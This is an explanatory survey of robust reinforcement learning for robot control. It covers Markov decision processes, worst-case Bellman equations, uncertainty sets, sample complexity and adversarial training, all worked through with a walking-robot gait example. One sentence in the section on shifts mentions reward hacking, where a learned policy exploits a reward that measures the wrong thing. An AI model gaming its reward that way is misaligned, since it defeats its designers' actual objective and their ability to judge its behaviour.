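# Robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty: robustness, safety and generalisation in control

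## Reinforcement learning for control, and how the real system can differ from the model

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward. Engineers use this method for legged robots, robot arms and vehicles. They usually train in a simulator first, because current algorithms need a great many trials and repeated falls would break a real machine. The simulator is a model of the machine, and it is always a little wrong. For example, the simulated friction may be inaccurate, a real motor may respond later than the simulated one, or the floor at the customer's site may differ from the one in the lab. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers that keep working despite such errors.

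### The decision process and its Bellman equation

The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework from 1950s operations research. At each step the system is in some state s, which for a walking robot might be the joint angles, joint speeds and trunk tilt. The controller picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The system then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the controller receives a reward R(s, a). A policy π maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) points out that control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and that they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

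"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A designer can always satisfy this condition by including the relevant history in the state, though this makes the state larger.

The aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy scores slightly higher if it reaches the reward sooner. The factor also determines how far into the future rewards have much effect on the policy. With γ = 0.95 this horizon is about 20 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 0.4 seconds for one that acts fifty times a second.

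The value function V(s) of a policy is the return it can expect when it starts from s. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, a state is worth the reward of the best action now plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads. A long planning problem thereby shrinks to a one-step comparison, repeated at every state. Take a short corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the goal square at its end, and γ = 0.9. The square next to the goal is worth 1, the one before it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the best action everywhere is to move towards the larger number. With γ = 0 only the square beside the goal has any value. With γ = 1 all squares are worth the same, and the values no longer show which way to walk.

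Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls to a tenth of its initial size within 22 passes. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, which cannot be listed in a table, so learning algorithms fit neural networks to sampled experience instead. Many of these algorithms still use the same recursion.

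All of this takes P as given. Value iteration finds the best policy for the P it uses, but does not show how well that policy would do if P were slightly different. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe the need for exact transition probabilities as often prohibitive in practice, since in reinforcement learning these are estimated from data and carry statistical error. Learning from simulated trials does not avoid this problem, because the trials come from the simulator's P.

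Small errors in the model also compound over an episode. A walking robot that keeps its balance with probability 0.99 at each step in the model gets through a hundred steps about 37% of the time. If the true probability is one percentage point lower, at 0.98, it gets through 13% of the time, roughly a third of the predicted rate.

### Known randomness and ignorance of the model

An MDP handles only one of two kinds of uncertainty well. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a car. If an engineer applies the same force to the car many times, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the natural variability of the process, and transition probabilities describe it well. If the engineer knows only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1050 kg, the uncertainty about the mass is epistemic,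 meaning a lack of knowledge about a quantity that has one definite value. Weighing the car would remove this uncertainty, but the variation in speed would remain however precise the instruments.

Badings and colleagues argue that assigning probabilities to the masses is unjustified without information about which are more likely, though they accept that probabilistic models can capture epistemic uncertainty when the likelihoods are known. A Bayesian would reply that a designer can nearly always state some prior. The disagreement matters in practice because a designer needs probabilities, not just a range, to average over models.

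Suppose a robot has to walk across a room and can use a fast gait or a careful one. The fast gait earns a reward of 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls. On a dry floor it falls with probability 0.1, so the average reward is 9. On a wet floor it falls with probability 0.5, so the average is 5. With the careful gait, the robot never falls and earns 6 on either floor.

If the robot knew whether the floor was wet or dry, it could choose its gait with the ordinary Bellman calculation, which favours the fast gait on dry floors (9 against 6) and the careful one on wet floors (6 against 5). Slips are random, but their probabilities are known. The robot does not know which floor it is on. A thousand more simulated crossings of a dry floor would give a more exact estimate of the 0.1 slip probability, but would not help the robot identify the floor.

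This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The nominal model is the designer's best single guess about the system, which might be a dry floor. The uncertainty set is the set of models that the designer assumes includes the true system, in this case dry and wet floors. The type of floor is the context, a hidden parameter that determines which version of the system the policy faces.

The designer also overlooked the foam mats in some rooms, so the model doesn't include them. On foam, the careful gait, with its short, low steps, gets stuck and earns 1, while the fast gait earns 4.

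| Average return | Dry | Wet | Foam (not in the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Careful gait | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Which of the two gaits to install depends on what the designer knows about the floors, whether the robot can learn more about them as it walks, and how bad a fall would be.

### Where a difference can enter

The floors differ in their dynamics, but a model can also be wrong in other ways. Researchers call any difference between training and use a shift, and they sort shifts by where they enter the loop between controller and machine. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) considers shifts in the parts of the MDP, namely observations, actions, transitions and rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, adds timing and "semantics", which here means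 the appearance of the scene or the goal of the task.

| Shift | What changes | A physical instance |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the policy receives about the state | A joint-angle sensor reads two degrees too high |
| Action | The command that reaches the machine | A worn motor delivers less torque than the policy asked for |
| Dynamics | How the machine responds to the same executed command | The floor is wet, or the robot carries a heavy pack |
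| Reward or cost | The feedback used for learning or for judging safety | A bump sensor that counts collisions misses the light ones |
| Timing | The delay between sensing, deciding and moving | A camera image arrives 40 milliseconds late |
| Appearance or goal | The scene, or what the task requires | The lights are dimmer, or the shelf to walk to has moved |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice than in the table. An action shift alters the command before the machine executes it, whereas a dynamics shift alters the effect of a correctly executed command. But if a robot's steps are too short, the cause may be a weak motor or a sticky floor, and its sensor readings may not be enough to distinguish the two. Changes in appearance or goal can also fall under several rows. Dim light changes only the observations, while a moved shelf can also change the transitions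 and the reward.

Timing has its own row because delays break the Markov assumption. When commands take effect late, the next state depends on earlier commands that are still pending as well as on the current state. The designer can restore the assumption by adding the queue of pending commands to the state, if the length of the delay is known.

Unlike the other shifts, reward shift does not change the behaviour of a finished policy that does not read its reward. It does harm during learning, or when a safety monitor relies on the faulty cost signal. Chen and colleagues treat it as noisy or biased feedback on the right objective. A reward that measures the wrong thing is a separate problem, usually called reward hacking, and a more accurate model of the dynamics does not fix it.

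Two shifts that affect the same part of the system can need different remedies if they vary differently over time. Averaging a few sensor readings removes most of the noise that changes at every step, but no amount of averaging removes an offset that stays constant for the whole episode. Other shifts develop gradually, as when a motor warms up, or come in bursts, such as a shove from a passer-by. In adversarial tests, an algorithm computes the disturbance, within a size limit, that most degrades the policy's performance. A compound shift combines several shifts, such as a heavy pack, a late camera image and a wet floor. Chen and colleagues note that robustness to one shift need not extend to others or to their combinations, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the shift.

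### Robustness, safety and generalisation

Three lines of research grew up around these problems: robustness, safety and generalisation, each with its own measure of success. Earlier surveys mostly covered one line at a time. The 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues put all three into one framework and defined them on the same decision process. Its running example is a self-driving car, which has to cope with disturbed camera and lidar readings, must not crash during or after training, and should be able to drive in cities, weather and seasons it did not train in.

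Write J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π in a system with transition probabilities P. The robustness of π is its worst-case return, the lowest value of J(π, P) over all P in the uncertainty set:

robustness of π = min J(π, P), over P in the set

Xu and colleagues define it more broadly, so that the uncertain quantity may also be an observation, an action or a reward. Over the set of dry and wet floors, the careful gait scores 6 and the fast gait 5, but a score depends on both the policy and the set. The fast gait wins by 9 to 6 if the set holds only the dry floor, and by 4 to 1 if the designer adds foam to the set.

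Safety needs a second signal. Alongside the reward, each step produces a cost c, and the expected total cost has to stay within a budget d:

E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

An MDP with such a budget is a constrained MDP. Suppose each fall counts as 1 against a budget of 0.2 expected falls per crossing. The fast gait meets the budget on dry floors, with 0.1 expected falls, but exceeds it on wet ones, with 0.5. The careful gait meets it on both. The average return can't replace this test because it combines falls with other rewards, as in the fast gait's 9 on a dry floor, and a large enough reward for a quick crossing would offset any number of falls. A designer also has to decide whether the budget applies only to the finished policy or to every policy tried during training. Xu and colleagues describe the second, stricter requirement as harder and less studied.

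Generalisation is the return on contexts that the policy did not train on. These contexts may come from the same range as the training ones (in-distribution) or from outside it (out-of-distribution), as foam does for the robot. Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, is a standard in-distribution benchmark. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it as an illustration. A policy trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. Kirk and colleagues complain that much research measured neither kind of generalisation, because it tested policies in exactly the environment where they had trained.

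The definition does not specify whether the policy may keep learning in the new context. Kirk and colleagues study the strict "zero-shot" case, with no further training and no data from the test environment. Xu and colleagues allow some learning steps after the change. A policy with memory falls between these cases, because its parameters stay fixed but it can adapt by responding to what it has observed so far.

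Some papers report a generalisation gap, the training return minus the test return, which can be misleading. If the robot trains equally on dry and wet floors, the fast gait averages 7 in training and 4 on foam, a gap of 3. The careful gait falls from 6 to 1, a gap of 5. A robot that stands still earns nothing anywhere, so its gap is zero, even though both gaits earn more in training and on foam. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, not instead of it.

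The gaits show that a controller can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another. The careful gait has the better worst case over the stated set and stays within the fall budget there, but it fails on foam. The fast gait copes better with foam, but it has the lower worst case and exceeds the fall budget on wet floors. The robot that stands still on dry and wet floors is perfectly safe but doesn't do its task.

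A trained policy can also perform its task almost perfectly while failing completely on safety. Chen and colleagues tested policies on simulated robot arms opening a drawer, and counted the episodes in which the arm stayed within a cost budget for straining its joint limits. One policy was trained in simulators with randomly varied physics, a common method for improving robustness. It reached 99.6% on task performance but stayed within the budget in 0% of episodes. Another, trained with a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, matched that performance and stayed within the budget in 84%. This is a single task, and the policy that failed had no cost signal to learn from, so the result does not prove that varied physics makes a controller dangerous.

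Robustness, safety and generalisation still overlap as aims. Kirk and colleagues class robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation that uses worst-case optimisation to handle a particular kind of model error. Xu and colleagues observe that robustness to sensor noise amounts to generalising to the states around the training samples, and that a policy which is safe without disturbances may stop being safe under attack. They also hypothesise that progress on any of these aims tends to lower the best achievable task performance, because a cautious policy avoids some regions of high reward, and a network of limited size that must handle many systems may handle each one less well.

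### Five views of the same problem

Researchers disagree about how to design the walking robot. Some would define a set of possible floors and plan for the worst of them, using a robust version of the Bellman equation that takes the least favourable P in the set. Others would train the robot against an adversary, a second learner that pushes it or tampers with its sensors where it is weakest, or penalise policies that react strongly to small disturbances. Domain randomisation trains the robot in many simulated rooms with randomly drawn floors, usually aiming for good average performance. A fourth approach is to have the robot identify the floor from its first few steps and adjust its gait. Others argue that falls should never be traded for speed, and would set a separate limit on falls that must hold even when the model is wrong.

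These approaches are often combined, but their supporters still disagree on empirical questions. The careful gait scores 3 points lower on every dry floor, and researchers dispute whether robustness has to reduce ordinary performance in this way or whether better training can avoid the loss. The foam example raises the question of whether a policy trained for one range of conditions gains anything outside it. Nearly all the training and much of the testing also take place in simulators, so the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the physical machine it imitates, remains a concern.

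## Planning for the worst model in a stated set

The main argument for planning against the worst model is that it gives the designer a guarantee before the robot takes a step. The designer states an uncertainty set U, and an algorithm looks for the policy whose lowest return over that set is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

Suppose the best policy's lowest expected return over all the floors in U is 6. If the real floor is in U, the policy's expected return on it is at least 6. The designer doesn't have to know which member of U is real, or how likely each one is. Averaging over simulated floors gives no such bound, since the average can be good even if the robot nearly always falls on one of them. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so the robot may still fall on a single crossing.

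In the 1980s, control engineers working on robust control sought feedback controllers that stabilise every plant within a stated distance of the nominal one. For Markov decision processes, the idea of planning for bounded model error goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973, but the theory in use today dates from the early 2000s. In *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, journal version 2005), Iyengar proved that the Bellman equation and value iteration carry over to the worst case under an independence condition called rectangularity.

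*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) addresses the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which are often far from accurate in practice. Their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), showed that a robust algorithm can have the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one. Iyengar objected that a first version of their work gave the right recursion but did not prove that its solution is the worst-case value.

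Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to compute a set that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence, say 95%. The policy with the best worst case over that set then achieves at least its computed worst-case value with the same confidence.

### The robust Bellman equation

The robust version of the equation has one extra minimisation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

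The minimum is over all probability distributions p in U(s, a), the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers possible for that state and action. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the policy picks an action and an adversary then picks the least favourable probabilities. This adversary is a minimisation in the equation, unlike the trained opponents in adversarial reinforcement learning.

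Before updating a state, robust value iteration finds, for each action, the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest average next-state value, and uses it in place of the nominal one. Iyengar proved that each pass still multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration, so the only extra work is the search for the worst distribution.

Take one such update, or backup, for the fast gait, leaving out discounting. The state "upright at the far wall" is worth 10, "fallen" is worth 0, and on the nominal dry floor their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary backup gives 9. Now let U(s, a) hold every distribution within a total-variation distance of 0.2. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary does most harm by moving all 0.2 from the best outcome to the worst, which leaves 0.7 and 0.3:

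0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

For a robustness radius ρ, the fast gait has a worst-case value of 9 − 10ρ. The careful gait has a value of 6 on either floor, so it is the better choice once ρ exceeds 0.3. At ρ = 0.4, the set is large enough to include the wet floor, where the fast gait leads to a fall half the time, and the fast gait's worst-case value is 5.

This comparison gives the careful gait a radius of zero because it never falls on a dry or wet floor. If the designer gave both gaits the same radius, the adversary could make the careful gait fall too. Its value would then be 6 − 6ρ, and the fast gait would have the higher value until ρ reached 0.75. The better gait therefore depends on where the designer places the uncertainty and how much there is.

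### Four ways to measure distance

Total variation is one of several distances in common use. The radii in the next table are chosen so that all four sets allow a fall probability of up to 0.3 in the example, and therefore give the fast gait a value of 7. The sets differ when falls are less likely under the nominal model.

| Set and radius | What the radius limits | Highest fall probability if nominal is 0.1 | If nominal is 0.01 | If nominal is 0 |
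|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.2 | Probability moved | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square, 0.444 | Squared changes, each divided by the nominal probability | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL), 0.154 | Average logarithm of the ratio of new to nominal probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, 0.2 | Probability moved times the distance it moves | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The Wasserstein row assumes that "upright" and "fallen" lie a distance of 1 apart. With only these two states, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, but the two differ when states are joint angles. Moving probability to a posture two degrees away uses very little of a Wasserstein radius, but it uses as much of a total variation radius as moving the same probability to a fall.

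Every model in a chi-square or KL set gives zero probability to any outcome that is impossible in the nominal model. The robot cannot fall with the careful gait in the nominal model, so that gait keeps its value of 6 in a KL set of any size. This is convenient if the nominal model includes every possible outcome. But if the robot can never get stuck in the simulator, no KL set around the simulator's model will include getting stuck, however large the radius.

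Searching for the worst distribution looks expensive, because it has as many unknowns as there are next states. For these sets, convex duality replaces it with an easier problem. For a KL set of radius δ around the nominal distribution p⁰, the lowest average value equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log E( exp(−V / λ) ) − λδ ]

where E is the average under p⁰. Only λ is unknown, and one can think of it as a price on distance from the nominal model. In the example the best λ is about 7.41, and the expression comes to 8.14 − 1.14 = 7, as it should. The exponential counts low values more heavily than high ones, so the falls weigh more than their nominal 10%. Iyengar found that for sets of this kind the robust backup costs only modestly more than the ordinary one, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The formula also uses only the nominal probabilities, so a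 learner can estimate it from simulator samples without ever seeing the worst case.

Many papers call this whole approach "distributionally robust", but the term has two meanings. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, a distributionally robust MDP has a set of probability distributions over models. For example, a designer might believe that between 10% and 30% of rooms have wet floors. In the worst case, 30% are wet, and the fast gait averages 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8, which beats the careful gait's 6. In a plain robust MDP over dry and wet floors, the fast gait's worst-case value is 5, so the careful gait is better. Most recent theory uses the term for an ordinary robust MDP whose set is a ball, like those in the table, around the nominal transition probabilities. Such a set contains no beliefs about how common wet floors are.

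### The link to risk measures

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure widely used in finance, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. On a dry floor, the fast gait falls in a tenth of crossings, so falls make up three tenths of the worst third, and the CVaR at α = 1/3 is 7. This matches the robust value because averaging over the worst third is the same as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to three, which raises the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.3. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe CVaR as a special case of a worst-case average over a divergence-based set.

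So a designer who trusts the 10% figure but dislikes falls can arrive at the same policy as one who is indifferent to risk but doubts the figure. The mathematics does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty in the car example.

In a task with many steps, a nested risk measure applies at every step and corresponds closely to the robust Bellman equation, while a static measure applies once, to the total over the whole episode. A designer who cares about the worst third of complete crossings wants a static measure, but the usual step-by-step recursion then generally fails because the best action depends on how much reward the robot has already lost. Chávez and Li restore the recursion by adding the accumulated cost to the state.

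### Why the set needs structure

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst transition probabilities at one state and action at a time. This gives the right answer only if the adversary's choice in one place leaves its options elsewhere unchanged. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this assumption. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the set of models is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. Under the weaker s-rectangularity, it is a product of one set for each state, and the transition probabilities for different actions in that state may depend on each other.

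The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example of how s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets differ. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Otherwise, each action leads to a bad state. Always taking the same action may lead to the bad state every time, but a policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time for every p. An s-rectangular set can express this link between the actions, but an (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose each action's probability separately, so it sends both actions to the bad state and the coin toss gains nothing. This is why the best policy may have to randomise under s-rectangularity, whereas a fixed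 action for each state is enough under (s, a)-rectangularity.

Without any such structure the problem is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed and only its worst-case return has to be computed. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The difficulty arises because the return contains products of transition probabilities from different states, since the robot has to get through the first stretch of floor to reach the second. If the adversary's choices at different states are independent, it can work backwards and do the most harm at each state in turn. But when the choices are linked, the worst choice for the tenth stretch may rule out the worst choice for the third, and in general the algorithm has to search through combinations. Twenty stretches that may each be wet or dry have more than a million combinations.

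If U is a short list of complete models, the designer can find a policy's worst-case return by computing its return in each model and taking the lowest. But *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a case in which the best policy is NP-hard to find even though a policy's worst-case return is easy to compute. Gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can get stuck in that case at a policy that is only locally best. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for sets that are rectangular in their transitions but have linked costs.

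Rectangular problems are much easier, though not trivial. Suilen and Pérez prove that for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time, and so does finding the best one when the discount factor is fixed. They also show that a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every discount factor would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, which are two-player games on graphs.

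### What rectangularity costs

Suppose the robot must cross two stretches of floor, and the designer knows that exactly one is wet. The rewards for the two stretches are added together, and the robot gets up again after a fall. Walking fast on both earns 9 + 5 = 14 whichever stretch is wet, and walking carefully on both earns 12. The fast plan is better both in the worst case and on average.

A rectangular set cannot express that only one stretch is wet. Its worst case for the fast plan has both stretches wet, for a value of 5 + 5 = 10, so the algorithm picks the careful plan. The guarantee is still valid, because the careful plan does earn 12, but the robot gives up 2 points to guard against both stretches being wet, which cannot happen.

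A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the model separately in each state, even when one hidden cause affects many states. A heavy payload, for example, changes a robot's response by related amounts in every posture, but this adversary can load the robot in one posture and unload it in the next. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from sets that link the uncertainty across states and relaxes them into rectangular ones to make planning feasible. The relaxed set still contains the true model, so the guarantee holds, but the adversary's extra freedom can lower the computed value and cannot raise it.

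Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose again each time the robot returns to a state. Iyengar calls this the dynamic model and contrasts it with a static model, in which the probabilities are unknown but fixed. The two give the same worst-case value for a policy that looks only at the current state. They differ for a policy with memory, which can learn about the floor if it stays the same but not if it may change at every step. Li and Shapiro (2023) examine the same contrast between game and static formulations, and how rectangularity connects them. Most physical parameters, such as a robot's mass, are closer to the static model, so assuming that an adversary keeps changing them is unrealistically pessimistic.

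Researchers have tried several ways to relax the assumption. K-rectangular sets can limit how many states deviate from the nominal model. In the example, the planner would record in the state whether the robot has already met a wet stretch, so that it no longer treats the second stretch as wet after the first. This makes the state larger and the policy dependent on history. In r-rectangular sets, every transition is a mixture of a few shared factors, such as grip and slope, and the adversary chooses the factors independently.

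The benefit of this second idea is in doubt. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that if rewards may depend on the next state, only s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets allow a policy to be evaluated step by step. The r-rectangular sets also qualify if rewards depend only on the current state and action, but a policy's worst-case value is then the same as over the smallest rectangular set containing the original, so excluding the extra models does not improve the guarantee. They conclude that this severely undermines the need for the known non-rectangular models. Their result covers only methods based on the Bellman recursion.

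An alternative is to search over policies directly by following gradients, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) does. The paper also reviews earlier methods, one of which was accurate only for small sets, while another could miss the worst model for a given policy. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), the newer algorithms find the true worst case for a given policy but require significant computation.

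For tasks judged by average reward per step over an unlimited time, that 2026 paper instead considers algorithms that keep learning during use and whose total regret grows more slowly than time. The reward lost while learning doesn't lower such an algorithm's long-run average, which is therefore as high as possible on whichever fixed model it faces, whether or not the set is linked. But the first thousand steps don't affect a long-run average either, and a real robot may break during them, so the paper also studies what the policies earn early on.

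### How much data a robust policy needs

So far the nominal probabilities were given. A learner usually has to estimate them from samples, and theorists ask how many samples it takes to get within ε of the best worst-case return. The standard setting has S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. Apart from constants and logarithms, the ordinary problem needs

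S × A / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

samples. For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.95 and an error of 1 on a return of at most 20, this is about four million.

A robust learner has to prepare for models it never samples. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that whether this takes more data than the ordinary problem depends on the uncertainty set. Total variation sets need no more data, and much less if the radius is large, while chi-square sets can need far more. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, restate these bounds and add new ones for KL sets. The next table applies the formulas to the three sets that gave the fast gait a value of 7, with γ = 0.95 and every possible transition having a probability of at least 0.1.

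| Set and radius | Samples needed, relative to the ordinary problem |
|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.2 | About a quarter |
| KL, 0.154 | Between 4 and 13 times |
| Chi-square, 0.444 | Between 10 and 14 times |

These ratios are rough because the formulas leave out constants. But the sets give the same value for the fast gait, while the amount of data they require differs by a factor of ten or more.

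Learning with a total variation set takes few samples because the adversary brings the values of all states closer together. At every step it can send the system from any state to the worst one with probability 0.2, so no state can have a much higher value than the worst. At γ = 0.95 the values can differ by at most about 4, instead of 20, and values in a narrower range are easier to estimate. A chi-square or KL adversary multiplies the probabilities of rare bad outcomes, and with them the errors in their estimates. The learner then needs many samples to see a rare outcome often enough to estimate its probability well.

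For KL sets, the earliest bounds contained a factor exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is nearly 500 million at γ = 0.95. Wang and colleagues reduced the upper figure to 13 times that of the ordinary problem, from about 200 times under the best previous bound. They also show that when the radius is very small, learning a robust policy needs no more data than learning an ordinary one. When the radius is very large, the adversary can force any transition that has a positive probability. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, which takes about one over the smallest positive transition probability in samples per state and action. If the rarest kind of fall happens once in a thousand tries, that is about a thousand samples. Between these extremes, their upper and lower bounds still differ.

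Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, settled the corresponding question for average reward and total-variation sets, up to logarithmic factors. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is undefined without discounting, so they use the "span", which measures how much a good or bad starting state matters in total. They prove that the best robust average is below the best ordinary average by at most the radius times the nominal span. With a radius of 0.01 and a span of 20, the difference is at most 0.2 per step. A designer who can tolerate an error of about that size can solve the ordinary problem and get a sufficiently robust policy. A designer who needs a smaller error needs additional data, in proportion to the radius times the square of the robust span. If that span is also 20, this means about a fifth more data.

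A walking robot can collect samples only from the states along its path. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) gives a bound for learning from one such path with total-variation sets. Q-learning stores an estimated return for each state and action, and after every step it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the value of the next state. The paper's version sometimes replaces the next state with a bad one. In the running example, the robot crosses safely 90 times in 100, and the algorithm treats 20 of those crossings as falls. This leaves 70 safe crossings and 30 falls, which matches the adversary's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

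The method needs no more data than the standard bound for ordinary Q-learning, and less when the radius exceeds 1 − γ. It still needs about 1/(1 − γ) times the minimum possible, a gap that Jiao and Li think Q-learning cannot avoid. However, it uses much less memory than a method that estimates every transition probability. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores on the order of 10,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

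### What the guarantee rests on

These data bounds assume a finite table of states and actions, known rewards and a rectangular set. The average-reward result also requires that, under every policy and every model in the set, the system settles into a single recurring group of states, so that an early fall cannot trap it permanently. Jiao and Li's result requires a path that keeps returning to every state and action. Few robots meet such conditions, and for large neural networks the theorems are more useful for understanding what determines how much data learning needs than for calculating the number of samples.

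The most important assumption is that the set contains the true model. The sample bounds give the amount of data needed to find a good policy for a given set around the simulator, and they would hold even if the true model were far outside that set.

When the error comes from limited data, statistics can supply the set. Iyengar derives a KL radius from the number of samples, using a standard large-sample approximation. With 100 recorded crossings and 10 falls, a 95% region has a radius of about 0.019. It allows a fall probability of up to 0.16 and guarantees the fast gait about 8.4. With 1,000 crossings and the same rate of falls, the guarantee rises to about 8.8. The 95% confidence level applies to a single state and action, so covering thousands of them together at that level requires wider regions.

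Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves guarantees of this kind for continuous states too, and for all four distances in the first table. With a suitable radius, the computed worst-case cost is, with high probability, an upper limit on the policy's true cost. The usual practice is to plan as if the estimated probabilities were exact. Ramani gives a counterexample in which the cost predicted this way fails to be an upper limit at high confidence levels, however many samples the designer collects.

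But a region computed from dry-floor crossings covers only sampling error on dry floors. The wet floor, with its fall probability of 0.5, lies far outside it, and more dry-floor data would shrink the region further. Ramani's bound for use under changed conditions has two parts, a statistical loss that typically vanishes as data accumulate and a loss from the change in conditions that remains. To cover that change, the designer has to widen the set by judgement, and how to do this in practice depends partly on how much performance robustness sacrifices in ordinary conditions.

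Widening the set can make the robust choice less cautious. For example, adding a foam floor to the set of dry and wet floors switches the choice from the careful gait back to the fast one.

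## Training against an adversary or with a penalty on sensitivity

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires specifying an uncertainty set and searching it at every state and action. A widely used simulated humanoid has a state of 376 numbers, and few designers could write down a set that covers soft floors, worn gears and loose cables. Supporters of adversarial training argue that the designer doesn't have to, because a second learner can search for the disturbances that hurt the current policy most, and the policy can then train on those. Other researchers add a penalty to the training objective so that the policy's actions change less when its inputs change slightly. Both methods work with large neural networks, but they lose most of the guarantee that made worst-case planning attractive.

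### An opponent that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses the idea from robust control that a modelling error acts on a machine like an extra force. For example, a 5 kg pack on a stationary robot pulls it down with about 49 newtons, and extra friction acts like a force against the direction of motion. A policy that can cope with every force up to some size should therefore cope with many errors that nobody listed in advance.

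Their method, known as RARL, trains two neural networks in the same simulator. One is the policy π, and the other is an adversary ν that applies forces to the robot. Whatever reward the policy receives at a step, the adversary receives its negative. The aim is

max over π of [ min over ν of R(π, ν) ]

where R is the policy's expected total reward. Solving this game exactly is too expensive, so the algorithm alternates. It holds the adversary fixed and improves the policy for a set number of updates, then holds the policy fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because a policy that always meets the same opponent could learn to beat that opponent and nothing else.

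The designer chooses where the forces act and how large they may be. The adversary could push a one-legged hopper only on its foot, and a two-legged runner on its torso and both feet. The force limit acts as a robustness radius, since a limit of zero gives ordinary training and a very high limit lets the adversary make the task impossible.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points with standard masses and friction, then tested them with other values. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the baseline policies for most combinations of mass and friction. With no disturbances, the best RARL policies also did about as well as the baseline or better, earning rewards of 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker and 3,590 against 3,614 for the hopper. The adversary's behaviour was easy to interpret. When a cart balancing a pole was moving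 fast, the adversary pushed it in the same direction, because the cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

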